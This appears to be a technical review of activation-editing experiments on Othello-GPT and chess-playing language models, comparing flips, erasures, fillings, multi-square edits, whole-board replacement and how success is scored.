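Researchers can't easily tell whether a successful edit worked for the wrong reason, because nobody has a full description of how a trained network computes its answers. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding their own hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, so they did not change the models' normal answers. After each edit, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and see whether the edit still succeeded.

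Checking how far an edited activation lies from real ones did not catch edits that succeeded through a hidden pathway. On a task where models chose between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these edits, which tended to lie closer to real activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the model's decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success may need a larger edit.

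How researchers find the edit also matters. One popular method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction to produce the desired output. On the pronoun task, when the more easily detected kinds of pathway were present, 81% to 100% of this method's successes depended mostly on them.

Results on the unmodified models were more encouraging. For four standard kinds of edit, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on individual units outside their normal range. The exception was a version of alignment search barred from using the most obvious directions. In one of the four models, about 30% of this method's successes on a grammar task showed signs of relying on such units. However, the check missed almost all wrong-mechanism successes when planted pathways kept each unit within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal. It caught 80–94% when the pathways pushed single units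 out of range.

None of these experiments used Othello-GPT, but there are two reasons to expect fewer false successes there. First, the gradient method and vector addition target a probe's reading of the board and do not train the edit to produce particular moves, so they are less likely to reach the right answer by a shortcut. This advantage shrinks if researchers tune an edit by looking at the moves, as when Lee and colleagues tried strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 on each test case. Second, a hidden pathway in the pronoun task only has to push the model towards one of two words, whereas in Othello it would have to add and remove exactly the right moves across different squares and positions. That could happen by accident in a few cases, but is very unlikely in most of a thousand.

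### Should a test stay within the normal range?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, however, write in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that, to establish causality, it makes sense to test a network on activations that none of its inputs produce.

An intervention is meant to make the board and the move history disagree, which they never do in an activation from a real game. By this argument, an edited activation that could have come from a real game would be a poor test, because everything in it would again indicate the same board.

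Both sides have a point, and Grant and colleagues offer a way to reconcile them by treating the harm of leaving the normal range as dependent on the claim. Someone who wants to show that changing the internal board controls the predicted moves can leave that range freely, because the test is only whether the edit has that effect. Someone who wants to show that the model normally chooses its moves this way has to worry about hidden pathways, and so needs edits that break the link between board and history while disturbing as little else as possible.

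One candidate is activation patching, which copies activations from a real game instead of constructing them. In the four-move example, the researcher would run the model on C4, C5, E6, C3 and save its activation at the last move after some layer. The researcher would then run it on C4, C3, E6, C5, put the saved activation in the same place, and run the remaining layers. The model computes every number in the copied activation, and the method requires no probe or choice of strength. In Liu and Chen's unmodified models, none of the successes from copying whole activations relied heavily on units outside their range.

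Copying a saved activation from another game transfers everything the model has computed about that game, including any summary of its move history. If the predictions change to fit the new board, we learn that the activation contained the necessary information, but not whether that information took the form of a board. We would learn nothing from copying the activation after the last layer, because the model computes its prediction from that activation alone and would repeat its answer for the other game.

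A researcher can narrow this down by copying only the part of the activation that encodes D4. If $v$ is the probe's direction for that square, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + (v \cdot x_{\text{other}} - v \cdot x)\,v,$$

where $x_{\text{other}}$ comes from the other game. This leaves most of the old activation in place and guarantees that the signal for D4 has a realistic strength. But it combines parts of two real activations, which is exactly how the point (1, 1) ended up outside the circle.

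Copying a whole activation works only for natural cases, because it requires a real game that ends in the target board. Copying a single direction can also test unnatural cases, because it requires only a game in which the square being changed has the desired contents. For example, it could produce the unreachable board with C4 flipped, using any game in which C4 is black with Black to move.

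## Does it matter whether a disc is flipped, erased or added?

After the moves C4, C3, E6, C5, a researcher could flip the white disc on C4, erase it, or add a disc to an empty square such as D3. Each edit changes one square, but the three edits affect Black's legal moves differently.

| Edit | Black's legal moves | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B2, B3, B4, B5, D3 | – | – |
| Flip C4 to black | B2, B5, C2, C6, D3 | B3, B4 | C2, C6 |
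| Erase C4 | B2, B5, C4, D3 | B3, B4 | C4 |
| Fill D3 with white | B2, B3, B4, B5, C2, D2 | D3 | C2, D2 |

Flipping a disc changes only which discs flank which, and the same squares stay occupied. Erasing a disc also frees its square. In this case that square is C4, and Black can legally play there, so a correct answer includes C4 even though it is already in the transcript. No training game contains the same move twice, so a model that relied on the move history alone would leave out C4.

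Filling D3 blocks the move there. The model could stop predicting D3 just by detecting that the square is occupied, but it can predict C2 and D2 only by combining the new disc with the black discs on E4 and D5.

### Adding a direction

Most experiments since 2022 have made these edits by vector addition. Let $w_{s,c}$ be a linear probe's direction for content $c$ on square $s$, so that its score for that content is the dot product $w_{s,c} \cdot x$. To give the square new contents $b$, Nanda and colleagues add a multiple of the matching direction at every layer:

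$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{s,b}.$$

This raises the probe's score for $b$ by $\alpha \lVert w_{s,b} \rVert^2$. The researcher has to choose the strength $\alpha$ in advance, whereas the gradient method can stop once the probe's output matches the target board.

Researchers can also subtract the direction for the old contents, or do both. Applied to a linear probe, the gradient method would do both, because

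$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x} \log p_s(b \mid x) = w_{s,b} - \sum_c p_s(c \mid x)\, w_{s,c}.$$

When the probe is almost certain of the old contents $c$, the right-hand side is close to $w_{s,b} - w_{s,c}$. Lee and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to all of a square's directions leaves the probe's predictions unchanged. Doing so would change an edit that adds $w_{s,b}$ alone but not one that adds the difference, which is an argument for using the difference.

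Like the gradient method, vector addition can affect other squares, because it changes the probe's scores for every direction that isn't perpendicular to the added one. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin found that the directions for neighbouring squares overlap. In one example, flipping A1 from white to black should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the probe then classified B2 as black too, and the model gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. The edit failed by the usual measure, but it is still evidence that the model uses the board the probe decoded, because the predictions matched that board after the edit.

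### Flips and erasures in Othello-GPT

Nanda and colleagues added erasures to the benchmark because Li and colleagues had tested only flips. They compared vector addition with the gradient method on both types of edit.

| Edit | Null baseline | Gradient method | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasure | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The type of edit makes almost no difference with the gradient method, but with vector addition, erasures produce a fifth as many errors as flips. The null baselines are nearly equal, so this gap is not explained by erasures requiring fewer changes to the predictions.

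If there were 1,000 cases of each type, vector addition produced about 100 mistakes on flips and 20 on erasures. If each failed edit caused six mistakes, about 17 flips and 3 erasures failed. Even then, chance would produce a split that uneven only about three times in a thousand.

Surprisingly, erasures did better than flips, even though erased boards are usually unreachable and they contradict the transcript more directly than flipped ones.

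The way the model represents empty squares may help explain the result. Nanda and colleagues calculated what the first layer's attention heads add to an activation when the transcript contains a move on a given square, and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions), so "empty" means roughly "not played". The probe classifies squares as empty or occupied with 76.8% accuracy before those attention heads run and 98.9% immediately afterwards.

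The model thus computes which squares are occupied almost at once, but continues computing the colours for several more layers. Later layers may therefore be more likely to undo a flip than an erasure. Lee and colleagues found another sign that information about occupancy is separate from information about colour. They trained a probe that builds all its directions from one vector for each square and one for each possible content. Among the content vectors, the main axis of variation separates empty from occupied, and the next separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

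This explanation is incomplete, because erasures should then also have an advantage under the gradient method, where the errors are nearly equal (0.11 and 0.12). Most of the gradient method's errors may come from a weakness that affects both types of edit, such as imperfect probes.

Lee and colleagues' own test set doesn't help answer this question. They mixed flips and erasures at random and reported the results together, and the errors were close to zero. They also tried many intervention strengths on each case, so any difference between the types would probably have been too small to see.

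### Removing a flip instead of a disc

Othello-GPT's activations also record which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect these discs, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed flips and false alarms, peaked at 97 out of 100. They then subtracted the "just flipped" direction from the activation for a disc that had just been flipped, without adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction. The average error was 0.486, against a null baseline of 1.686.

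Subtracting "just flipped" removed 71% of the error, compared with 96% for ordinary flips by vector addition, but the two results measure different things. An ordinary flip writes the new colour into the activation. Subtracting "just flipped" removes a fact about the last move, which can correct the predictions only if later layers use that fact to work out the disc's colour. The activation may also encode the colour separately, and the edit leaves that encoding unchanged. If the model uses both the fact and the separate encoding, we would expect a partial effect.

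A less interesting possible explanation is that the "just flipped" direction overlaps with the "yours" direction, because a disc that has just been flipped always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. Subtracting the "just flipped" direction would then be a weak version of an ordinary flip. Researchers could test this by removing the overlap from the "just flipped" direction and repeating the experiment.

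### Filling an empty square

Only the four central squares can be occupied without being played, so filling D3 in the example contradicts the transcript, whatever order the moves are played in. By contrast, playing the same moves in a different order can change the colour of D4.

Filling an empty square also requires a larger change than flipping a disc. Adding the "mine" direction to a square that holds an opponent's disc only has to change the disc's owner. On an empty square, the same edit also has to make the model treat the square as occupied.

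Baldwin nevertheless reports near-ideal predictions after filling an empty square with an edit at a single layer. The model was a new copy of Othello-GPT, trained on 5 million random games instead of 20 million. This is one example, so it shows that filling can work but not how often. The flip and erasure tests by Nanda and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues change only occupied squares. Baldwin's whole-board edits fill empty squares, but they also change the rest of the board.

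*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) has a similar example from chess. White has moved a pawn to e4 and Black has moved one to d5, and the model gives a 75.8% probability to White's pawn capturing Black's. The researchers edit the activations to put the black pawn back on d7 and move another from e7 to e5. This erases pawns from two squares and adds pawns to two others. White's pawn on e4 can no longer move, and the model now gives almost no probability to moving it, favoring a move by the pawn on d2.

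The result suggests that filling e5 worked, because otherwise White's pawn could still have advanced to that square. However, the model learned from human games and might have given that advance a low probability anyway.

### Removing a chess piece

Chess provides much larger tests of erasure. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, one with eight layers and one with 16, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models predict the written moves one character at a time. Each square can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour, which gives 13 possibilities. The best linear probe identifies the contents of 99.6% of squares correctly.

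For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen finds the model's top move and removes the piece that would make it. If that move advances a pawn from c2, for example, Karvonen subtracts the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations and deletes the pawn from a separate copy of the board. The model then samples five moves from its output probabilities, and a program checks whether they are legal.

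| Model | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal on the changed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Piece removed | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Piece removed | 85.4% | 92.0% |

These figures depend heavily on which piece is removed. Karvonen explains in *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, the blog post that preceded the paper, that removing a random piece would leave most legal moves legal, and the model would probably not have moved that piece anyway. Even an edit that did nothing would then score well. Removing the piece the model is most likely to move lowers the baseline to about 41%, because most of the unedited model's moves use the missing piece.

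This choice also means that an edit could score well just by stopping the model from moving the piece, even if the model still treated its square as occupied. Nearly all the model's other moves would remain legal, except where removing the piece exposes its own king. An edit that suppressed the piece's moves perfectly would therefore score close to 100%, higher than Karvonen's best result.

The figures for the original board are better evidence that the model treats the square as empty. After the edit, 14.6% of the 16-layer model's moves are illegal on the original board, but only 8.0% are illegal on the changed one, so at least 6.6% of its moves are legal only because the piece was removed. These moves go to the vacated square or pass through it, as when a queen on d3 moves to c2 after the pawn there is removed. For the eight-layer model, at least 8.6% of moves are legal only for this reason.

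#### How the edit is made

In chess, Karvonen got the best results by subtracting the direction for the removed piece. Also adding the direction for an empty square lowered the success rate, although Nanda and colleagues erased Othello discs by adding "empty", with an error of 0.02. In Othello, a square outside the starting four is empty unless the transcript includes a move there. A chess square can be vacated and reoccupied many times, so the model has to compute whether it is empty, and the probe's direction may be less useful for editing.

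The strength of the edit also matters. If it is too weak, the model keeps outputting moves for the removed piece, and if it is too strong, the model produces random characters. Karvonen estimated an upper limit on the success rate by trying a range of strengths for each move and looking for one that gave legal moves. This succeeded about 98% of the time, but it requires checking the model's output to choose the strength. Karvonen also tried setting the strength so that the probe's score for the removed piece always reached the same value. This did 1–2% worse than a single fixed strength, so bringing the probe's score to the same value evidently does not guarantee a consistent effect on the model.

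Editing one layer at a time in the eight-layer model gave the following success rates.

| Layer edited | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the best single layer comes within five percentage points of editing several. Editing the last layer barely beats the 41.0% baseline, which fits the finding in Othello that late edits leave too little computation to work out new moves. Edits at the first two layers did worse than no edit, so they must have damaged the model's computation.

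Even the best edits have side effects. In Karvonen's example, removing the pawn on c2 also made the probe's readings of the other white pawns less distinct.

#### A larger test

Davis and colleagues repeated the removal test with a 12-layer model trained on 94 million games. They summed the probability the model assigned to legal moves instead of sampling a few moves. Across 498,058 edits, the model assigned an average of 88.8% of its probability to moves that were legal on the changed board, compared with 41% without an edit. These figures closely match Karvonen's, which is reassuring because the models, move notation and scores all differ.

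They also added random vectors of the same length as the real edits. The model's top choice stayed the same in 98.75% of these cases, compared with only 0.05% after a real edit, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the effect. But this control is easy to pass, because a random vector in 768 dimensions barely overlaps with any particular direction. A more demanding control would remove the same type of piece from a different square and check that the model's top choice stays the same.

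This test has the same weakness as Karvonen's. Davis and colleagues' model writes a move as a starting square followed by a destination, and the score counts any square that could be part of a legal move, so an edit would score well even if it only stopped the model from choosing the removed piece's square.

In the large sample, removing black pieces worked worst for queens on White's back row, especially on a1. Black pawns promote there, usually to queens, and Davis and colleagues suspect that the poor results are connected to the model's difficulty in predicting promotions, which are rare in its training data.

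### Directions learned under other rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested whether directions learned from one set of rules can edit boards governed by another. They trained transformers of the same size as Othello-GPT on mixtures of two games. One variant, NoMidFlip, is like standard Othello except that a move flips only the two outermost discs in a flanked line. Another, DelFlank, starts from a different position, lets players move to any square next to one of their own discs, and deletes flanked discs instead of flipping them.

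Chawla and colleagues trained separate probes on each game in a mixture, then flipped or erased discs by adding the probes' directions at all eight layers. Directions from standard Othello worked nearly as well on DelFlank boards as DelFlank's own directions. The two games produce different patterns of discs from the same moves, so this result makes it less likely that the probes had picked up patterns specific to one game.

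The size of the edits may account for some of this success, since a large enough edit could work even if its direction is only roughly right. The directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, so adding a direction from standard Othello moves the activation about two-thirds as far along the matching DelFlank direction as adding the DelFlank direction itself would. Chawla and colleagues used a strength of 5, which they had not fully optimised, and they warn that editing every layer may overdo the change.

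In the model trained on standard Othello and NoMidFlip, the "empty" directions were nearly identical for both games. Neither game empties a square, so the same moves leave the same squares occupied in both. The directions for "mine" and "yours" differed most on squares where the two sets of rules often give different colours. We might therefore expect erasures to transfer between these games at least as well as flips, but Chawla and colleagues report the results for both together.

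### What could explain the differences?

The most direct comparison is still Nanda and colleagues' 0.10 for flips and 0.02 for erasures. The gap could arise because the model represents emptiness more cleanly than colour, or because of the choice of test cases. They describe an erasure as emptying a previously played square, which would exclude the four central squares. The flips may include those squares, where discs often change colour during a game. A single value of $\alpha$ might also suit erasures better than flips.

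To isolate the type of edit, researchers could compare flipping and erasing the same disc in the same transcript. In the example, either edit to C4 makes B3 and B4 illegal. The edits differ only in the moves they make legal, which are C2 and C6 for the flip and C4 for the erasure.

The gap between Othello and chess is even weaker evidence about the type of edit. Karvonen's chess removals left 8% of moves illegal, while Othello erasures were almost perfect, but the chess models had to represent more possible contents for each square and learned from human games. Karvonen notes that earlier researchers had poor results editing an Othello model trained on human games, so the training data alone may account for much of the difference.

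Researchers could use DelFlank to test whether erasures succeed in standard Othello because "empty" there simply means "not played". Squares in DelFlank can become empty again, so a model has to calculate which ones are occupied, much as it calculates colours in the standard game. If erasures still produced fewer errors than flips in a model trained on DelFlank, the "not played" signal could not be the reason. The comparison would need a separate null baseline for each type of edit, because erasing an opponent's disc in DelFlank changes at most one legal move. Chawla and colleagues have published their models and probes, so others could run this test without training anything new.

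## What happens when more than one square is changed?

Changing more squares doesn't always make a test harder. The size of an edit can mean the number of squares it changes, the number of legal moves it adds or removes, or the distance it moves the activation, and these measures often give different results.

### Three measures of size

After the moves C4, C3, E6, C5, Black has discs on D5, E4, E5 and E6, and White has discs on C3, C4, C5 and D4. Black can play B2, B3, B4, B5 or D3. Suppose a researcher edits this position by adding one vector of length 1 for each changed square, with all the vectors perpendicular to each other.

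| Edit | Squares changed | Moves lost | Moves gained | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip C4 | 1 | B3, B4 | C2, C6 | 1 |
| Flip C4 at double strength | 1 | B3, B4 | C2, C6 | 2 |
| Flip C4 and D4 | 2 | B3, B4, D3 | B6, C2, C6 | 1.41 |
| Move the black disc from E6 to F6 | 2 | none | none | 1.41 |

Moving the disc from E6 to F6 changes two squares, but Black's legal moves stay the same, so a model that ignored the edit would get a perfect score. Doubling the strength of the C4 flip moves the activation farther than any other edit in the table, yet the correct answer doesn't change.

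Distance is also a poor guide to an edit's effect, because the direction matters so much. In the chess experiments by Davis and colleagues, random vectors as long as those that removed a piece had little effect. Adding the model's own activation from six tokens later in the same game, usually three turns on, disrupted the model badly, even though it was scaled to the same length. Moves legal on the current board received only 55% of the probability, down from 99.7%, and moves legal on the later board received 62%. The later activation encodes a real board, but Davis and colleagues added it to the old activation instead of substituting it, so the result mixed two boards.

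Their scaling rule fixes the total length of the edit, however many squares it changes. When they rearranged two black pawns, which changes four squares, the edit moved half as far along each square's direction as it would have for that square alone, assuming that the four directions are perpendicular and equally long. Under a rule that gives each square its own strength, the total length grows with the number of squares.

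Adding a single direction can even change the owner of every disc. Baldwin trained a probe that read whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy, then added the direction for the other player. Changing the turn without changing the discs swaps "mine" and "yours" on every occupied square. In one example, Baldwin made this edit after layer 1, and the later layers rebuilt most of the board from the other player's point of view. The predictions were nearly right, although two illegal moves were as likely as the legal ones. This edit changes something the model uses to calculate the board, so it affects many squares at once and doesn't show whether a researcher can edit them separately.

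### Spillover

The simplest way to edit several squares separately is to add their vectors. Baldwin did this for two discs after layer 4, turning the white disc on F2 black and a black disc white (on E5 according to the text, E6 according to the figure caption). The model stopped predicting the moves that had become illegal and gave the newly legal ones their full share of the probability. This is a single example, and Baldwin adjusted the strengths of the edits by hand.

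Adding vectors becomes riskier as the number of squares grows, because the directions overlap. In Baldwin's A1 example, one edit was enough to flip B2 as well. Let $u_s$ be the unit vector that a researcher adds for square $s$, with strength $\alpha_s$, and let $w_r$ be the probe's direction for some content of a square $r$ that should stay the same. The probe's score for that content changes by

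$$\Delta_r = \sum_s \alpha_s \,(w_r \cdot u_s).$$

A single edit adds only one term, which is usually small, but the terms from several edits around the same square can add up. Suppose the "mine" directions of neighbouring squares have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.15, and a researcher pushes all eight squares around D4 towards "mine" at strength 1. The "mine" score for D4 then rises by 1.2, more than the 1.0 it would gain from an edit to D4 itself. If half the edits were towards "mine" and half towards "yours", much of this spillover might cancel.

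Baldwin considers it infeasible to flip ten or more discs with local edits like these, but reports no test of this. Baldwin also leaves open where the overlap comes from. The model may not represent neighbouring squares fully separately, or the probe may have learned to use B2 as a weak clue to A1 because the two squares are correlated in real games.

### Replacing the whole board

To change many squares at once, Baldwin computes an entirely new activation from the target board. The probe for a given layer multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix $W$ with 512 columns and 192 rows, one row for each of the three possible contents of each square. The result, $y = Wx$, is a list of 192 scores. Baldwin's method runs this calculation backwards:

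1. Write down the scores $y^*$ that the probe should give for the target board. Baldwin chose them by looking at the probe's average log probabilities for each kind of content, and calls this probably the least rigorous part of the method.
2. Look for an activation $x^*$ that produces these scores, so that $Wx^* = y^*$. There are 192 equations and 512 unknowns, so if there is a solution at all, there are infinitely many.
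3. Take the shortest solution. A matrix called the pseudo-inverse, written $W^+$, gives it in one multiplication, $x^* = W^+ y^*$. If no row of $W$ is a weighted sum of the others, then $W^+ = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1}$. If the equations have no exact solution, the pseudo-inverse gives the shortest of the activations that come closest.
4. Replace the model's activation with $x^*$ and run the remaining layers.

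A small example shows the benefits and drawbacks of this. Suppose an activation has three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The probe's score for A1 is $x_1$ and its score for B2 is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, where a positive score means "mine" and a negative score means "yours". The probe doesn't use $x_3$, which holds other information. Both discs start as "yours", and the researcher wants to flip only A1.

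| Edit | Activation | Score for A1 | Score for B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −0.5, 3) | −1 | −1 |
| Add twice the A1 direction | (1, −0.5, 3) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace everything | (1, −2, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Change only the scores | (1, −2, 3) | 1 | −1 |

Adding the A1 direction flips B2 too. The pseudo-inverse avoids this because it takes the overlap between the two directions into account, but it also sets $x_3$ to zero. In Othello-GPT, Baldwin's replacement wipes out the activation along at least 320 of its 512 dimensions, and with it anything the model has computed there. The last row of the table shows a gentler alternative, which applies the pseudo-inverse only to the difference between the desired scores and the current ones:

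$$x' = x + W^+(y^* - Wx).$$

Baldwin expected the full replacement to make the model incoherent, but it didn't. In one example, the transcript had ten moves and the inserted board came from a different game. The model's probabilities were uneven, but they clearly separated moves that were legal on the inserted board from those that weren't.

For a larger test, Baldwin took two games and paired every partial transcript of one with every board from the other, replacing the activation after each layer in turn. The error was the total probability that the model assigned to illegal moves. Baldwin ran about 28,000 tests, which may all come from a single pair of games, since two games with 59 positions each, at eight layers, would give 59 × 59 × 8 = 27,848. If so, the average error would be a less reliable guide to other games. The comparison between layers would be more reliable, since every layer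 would be tested on the same pairs.

Replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probes read the board most accurately at layer 6. The board mostly reverted to the real one after an early replacement. According to Baldwin, the new activation in a late replacement lacked information the model needs to work out the legal moves.

This experiment is better evidence than single flips that the model uses a board representation. After a flip, most of the activation still comes from the real game, so the model might be making a small correction to moves it has already worked out. After a full replacement, the latest activation contains nothing from the real game. The later layers can still bring in information from earlier moves, but that information describes the original board and conflicts with the replacement. Baldwin suggests that this conflict explains the noise in the probe's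 readings after the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* raises the possibility of editing the activations at every move in the transcript, which might reduce the conflict.

### Swapping one move for another

The board swaps by Hazineh and colleagues are smaller than Baldwin's replacements but still change several squares. Suppose that in the position above Black plays B5, which flips C5. The researcher wants the model to represent the board as if Black had played D3 instead, which flips D4. That takes four changes: erasing the disc on B5, turning C5 back to white, putting a black disc on D3, and turning D4 black. White's legal moves should change from A6, B6, C6, D6, F4, F6 and F7 to E2, E3, F4, F5, F6 and F7.

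Every swap of this kind includes an erasure and a filling, because the two moves put a disc on different squares. Most also include flips. Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, in *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, note that the two boards can differ by many squares, and describe how they make the edit. They use gradient descent to search for an activation $z'$ from which the linear probe reads the whole target board $s'$:

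$$z' = \arg\min_{z} \mathcal{L}(Wz, s').$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ covers all 64 squares, so a search that accidentally flipped B2 would have to flip it back. Like the pseudo-inverse, this limits unintended changes in the probe's readings, but it can't prevent changes that the probe doesn't detect.

Chiu and colleagues also tried the swaps on a four-layer model. As in the eight-layer model, the swaps had almost no effect in the last two layers. Edits at layer 4 worked well in the larger model, where it is the halfway point, but failed in the smaller one, where it is the last layer. The number of layers left after the edit therefore seems to matter more than the number before it.

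The swaps also worked better early in the game than late, which Hazineh and colleagues attribute to surface statistics. In the other report, the same three researchers suspect instead that the difference comes from their measure, the cosine similarity between two sets of scores, which may behave differently when many moves are legal than when few are. The unedited predictions are also fairly similar to the target ones, since some moves are legal on both boards, such as F4, F6 and F7 in the example above. The average over 50 games is therefore good evidence about which layers to edit, but weak evidence that the model stops using the board late in the game.

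### Squares, colours and how they combine

Lee and colleagues tested combined edits with ordinary linear probes and with their tensor product probe. An ordinary probe learns 192 unrelated directions, one for each pairing of a square with a content. The tensor product probe instead learns a square embedding $r_s$ for each square and a colour embedding $f_c$ for each of the three contents, counting "empty" as a colour. In the version they used for most of their analysis, square embeddings have 52 dimensions and colour embeddings have two.

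To represent a disc on a square, the two embeddings have to be bound together. Multiplying every number in $r_s$ by every number in $f_c$ gives a table with 52 rows and two columns, written $r_s f_c^\top$. If $y(s)$ is the content of square $s$, the whole board is the sum of 64 such tables:

$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^\top.$$

To see how a probe can recover one square from this sum, multiply it by that square's embedding:

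$$r_s^\top B = \sum_t (r_s \cdot r_t)\, f_{y(t)}^\top.$$

If all the square embeddings had length 1 and were perpendicular, every term except the one for $s$ would vanish, leaving the colour embedding of the disc on $s$. But 64 vectors with 52 numbers each can't all be perpendicular, so the other squares interfere a little. In practice, the probe computes its table from the activation with a learned linear map, $B = M(x)$, and scores each possible content as $r_s^\top B f_c$. It still classifies 99% of squares correctly, and it has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

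To change a square from content $c$ to content $c'$, Lee and colleagues change the table by $r_s(f_{c'} - f_c)^\top$. For several squares, they add up the changes, each with its own strength $\beta_s$:

$$\Delta B = \sum_s \beta_s\, r_s (f_{c'(s)} - f_{c(s)})^\top.$$

They then use the pseudo-inverse of $M$ to turn the result into a vector of 512 numbers and add it to the activation. This is close to the last row of the three-number example, since it changes only what the probe measures. With the linear probes, they add one unit vector per square. They make both kinds of edit at every layer, at the latest move.

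On 1,000 test samples, the average errors were close to zero for both kinds of probe, even when Lee and colleagues combined several edits. These errors are smaller than Baldwin's pessimism about local edits would suggest, at least for the numbers of squares they tried. The result also means that controlling the model doesn't require separating squares from colours. Lee and colleagues claim only that the linear directions can be factorised as tensor products, not that the model itself computes them.

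The result is less impressive because of how they chose the edit strengths. They tried every combination of ten strengths per square, which gives 100 attempts per test sample for two squares and 1,000 for three, and evidently kept the best combination for each sample. This lowers the error in general. It is a particular problem for combined edits because, if flipping one disc weakens the edit to its neighbour, a higher strength for the neighbour can hide the interference. Chawla and colleagues avoided such tuning by using one strength for every case, but they changed only one square at a time.

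The square embeddings also help answer Baldwin's question about the source of the overlap. About 60% of each embedding's closest matches belong to squares that touch its own square on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explain 54% of the variation in how similar their embeddings are. Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, which they made by giving each pairing of square and content a random vector and adding up the 64 vectors for a real board. Random vectors for neighbouring squares have no systematic overlap, yet board distance still explained 24% of the variation. So a probe can pick up some overlap just from the way discs are arranged in real games. The higher figure for Othello-GPT suggests the model's activations contribute as well, so both of Baldwin's explanations are probably partly right.

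### Does the model represent each square independently?

A single flip leaves the other 63 squares as they were in a real game. Editing several squares can test whether a researcher can set their contents in any combination, and whether the model then computes the legal moves from all the new contents together. Whether a case tests this depends on which squares the researcher chooses.

| Edit | Black's legal moves |
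|---|---|
| None | B2, B3, B4, B5, D3 |
| Flip D5 to white | B2, B3, B4, B5, C6 |
| Flip E5 to white | B3, B4, B5, D3, F5 |
| Flip both | B3, B4, C6 |

Black can play B5 as long as there is a black disc on D5 or E5 to complete the line through C5. Flipping either disc alone leaves the move legal, and flipping both makes it illegal. If each edit made certain moves more or less likely regardless of any other edit, the two flips together would remove B2 and D3 and add C6 and F5, and the model would wrongly predict both B5 and F5. To get this case right, the model has to use the new contents of both squares at once. Flipping C4 and D4 wouldn't show whether it does this, because flipping both adds and removes exactly the same moves as the two separate flips combined.

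The contents of the target board matter too. For these larger edits, both Baldwin and Hazineh et al. took all their target boards from real games, where neighbouring squares tend to have related contents. A model that stored common patterns of several discs, instead of each square on its own, might still pass. A model that stored common patterns of chess pieces might likewise pass the example in which Davis et al. rearranged two pawns, because the target position, with a white pawn on e4 facing a black one on e5, is one of the most common openings in chess.

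Lee and colleagues choose discs at random. The target's discs must be connected and its legal moves must differ from the original ones, but the target doesn't have to come from a real game, so their combined edits should break up such patterns more often. Their near-zero errors are therefore the best evidence so far that squares are represented independently, even though the strengths were tuned. However, two discs chosen at random often affect different moves, and a model could handle many of those cases without combining the edits.

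Errors should also rise with the number of squares changed, even without interference. If each flip failed 5% of the time, independently of the others, two flips would both succeed in about 90% of cases, and ten would all succeed in about 60%. To detect interference, researchers would have to edit the same squares one at a time, at the same strengths, and check whether the combined edits fail more often than the single-edit failure rates would imply.

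## How is success scored, and can the scores be compared?

Most Othello studies count errors in the predicted moves, though not all in the same way, and the chess studies use different measures. Edits with a low error in one study may have worked as well as edits with a high success rate in another, or one of the two sets may have barely worked.

### Errors that come in pairs

The top-N error compares two sets of the same size, so errors come in pairs and an imperfect case has at least two. Li and colleagues' average of 0.12 on the natural subset therefore means that at most 6% of cases were imperfect. If each imperfect case had two pairs of errors, only 3% of cases were imperfect.

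Because errors come in pairs, the total over 1,000 cases must be even. The third decimal place of the average must therefore be even too. Nanda and colleagues' null baselines of 1.686 and 1.988 meet this condition, but their 2.723 for flips would mean an odd total of 2,723 errors. Perhaps they used slightly more or fewer than 1,000 cases, or sometimes compared sets of different sizes. The discrepancy is too small to affect their conclusions.

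A simpler score would check only whether the model's top move is legal on the target board. Li and colleagues avoided this because one edit changes few moves. In the position after C4, C3, E6, C5, Black can play B2, B3, B4, B5 or D3. Flipping C4 to black leaves three of those five moves legal, so a model that ignored the edit would still pass about 60% of the time.

### Why the null baseline is larger than the change

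The edits in Li and colleagues' benchmark add or remove an average of 2.12 legal moves in total, but the unedited model averages 2.68 errors on the natural subset and 2.59 on the unnatural one. Three edits to the same position show where the extra errors come from.

| Edit | Moves added | Moves removed | N | Error of the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a black disc on C6 | C2 | none | 6 | 2, or 0 with luck |
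| Erase the disc on C5 | none | B5 | 4 | 2, or 0 with luck |
| Flip C4 to black | C2, C6 | B3, B4 | 5 | 4 |

With a black disc on C6, C2 becomes legal in addition to the five moves that were legal before. The unedited model still ranks the five old moves highest, and the scorer fills the sixth place with whichever move the model ranks next. Unless that move is C2, the scorer counts two errors, one for including an illegal move and one for missing C2, although only one legal move changed.

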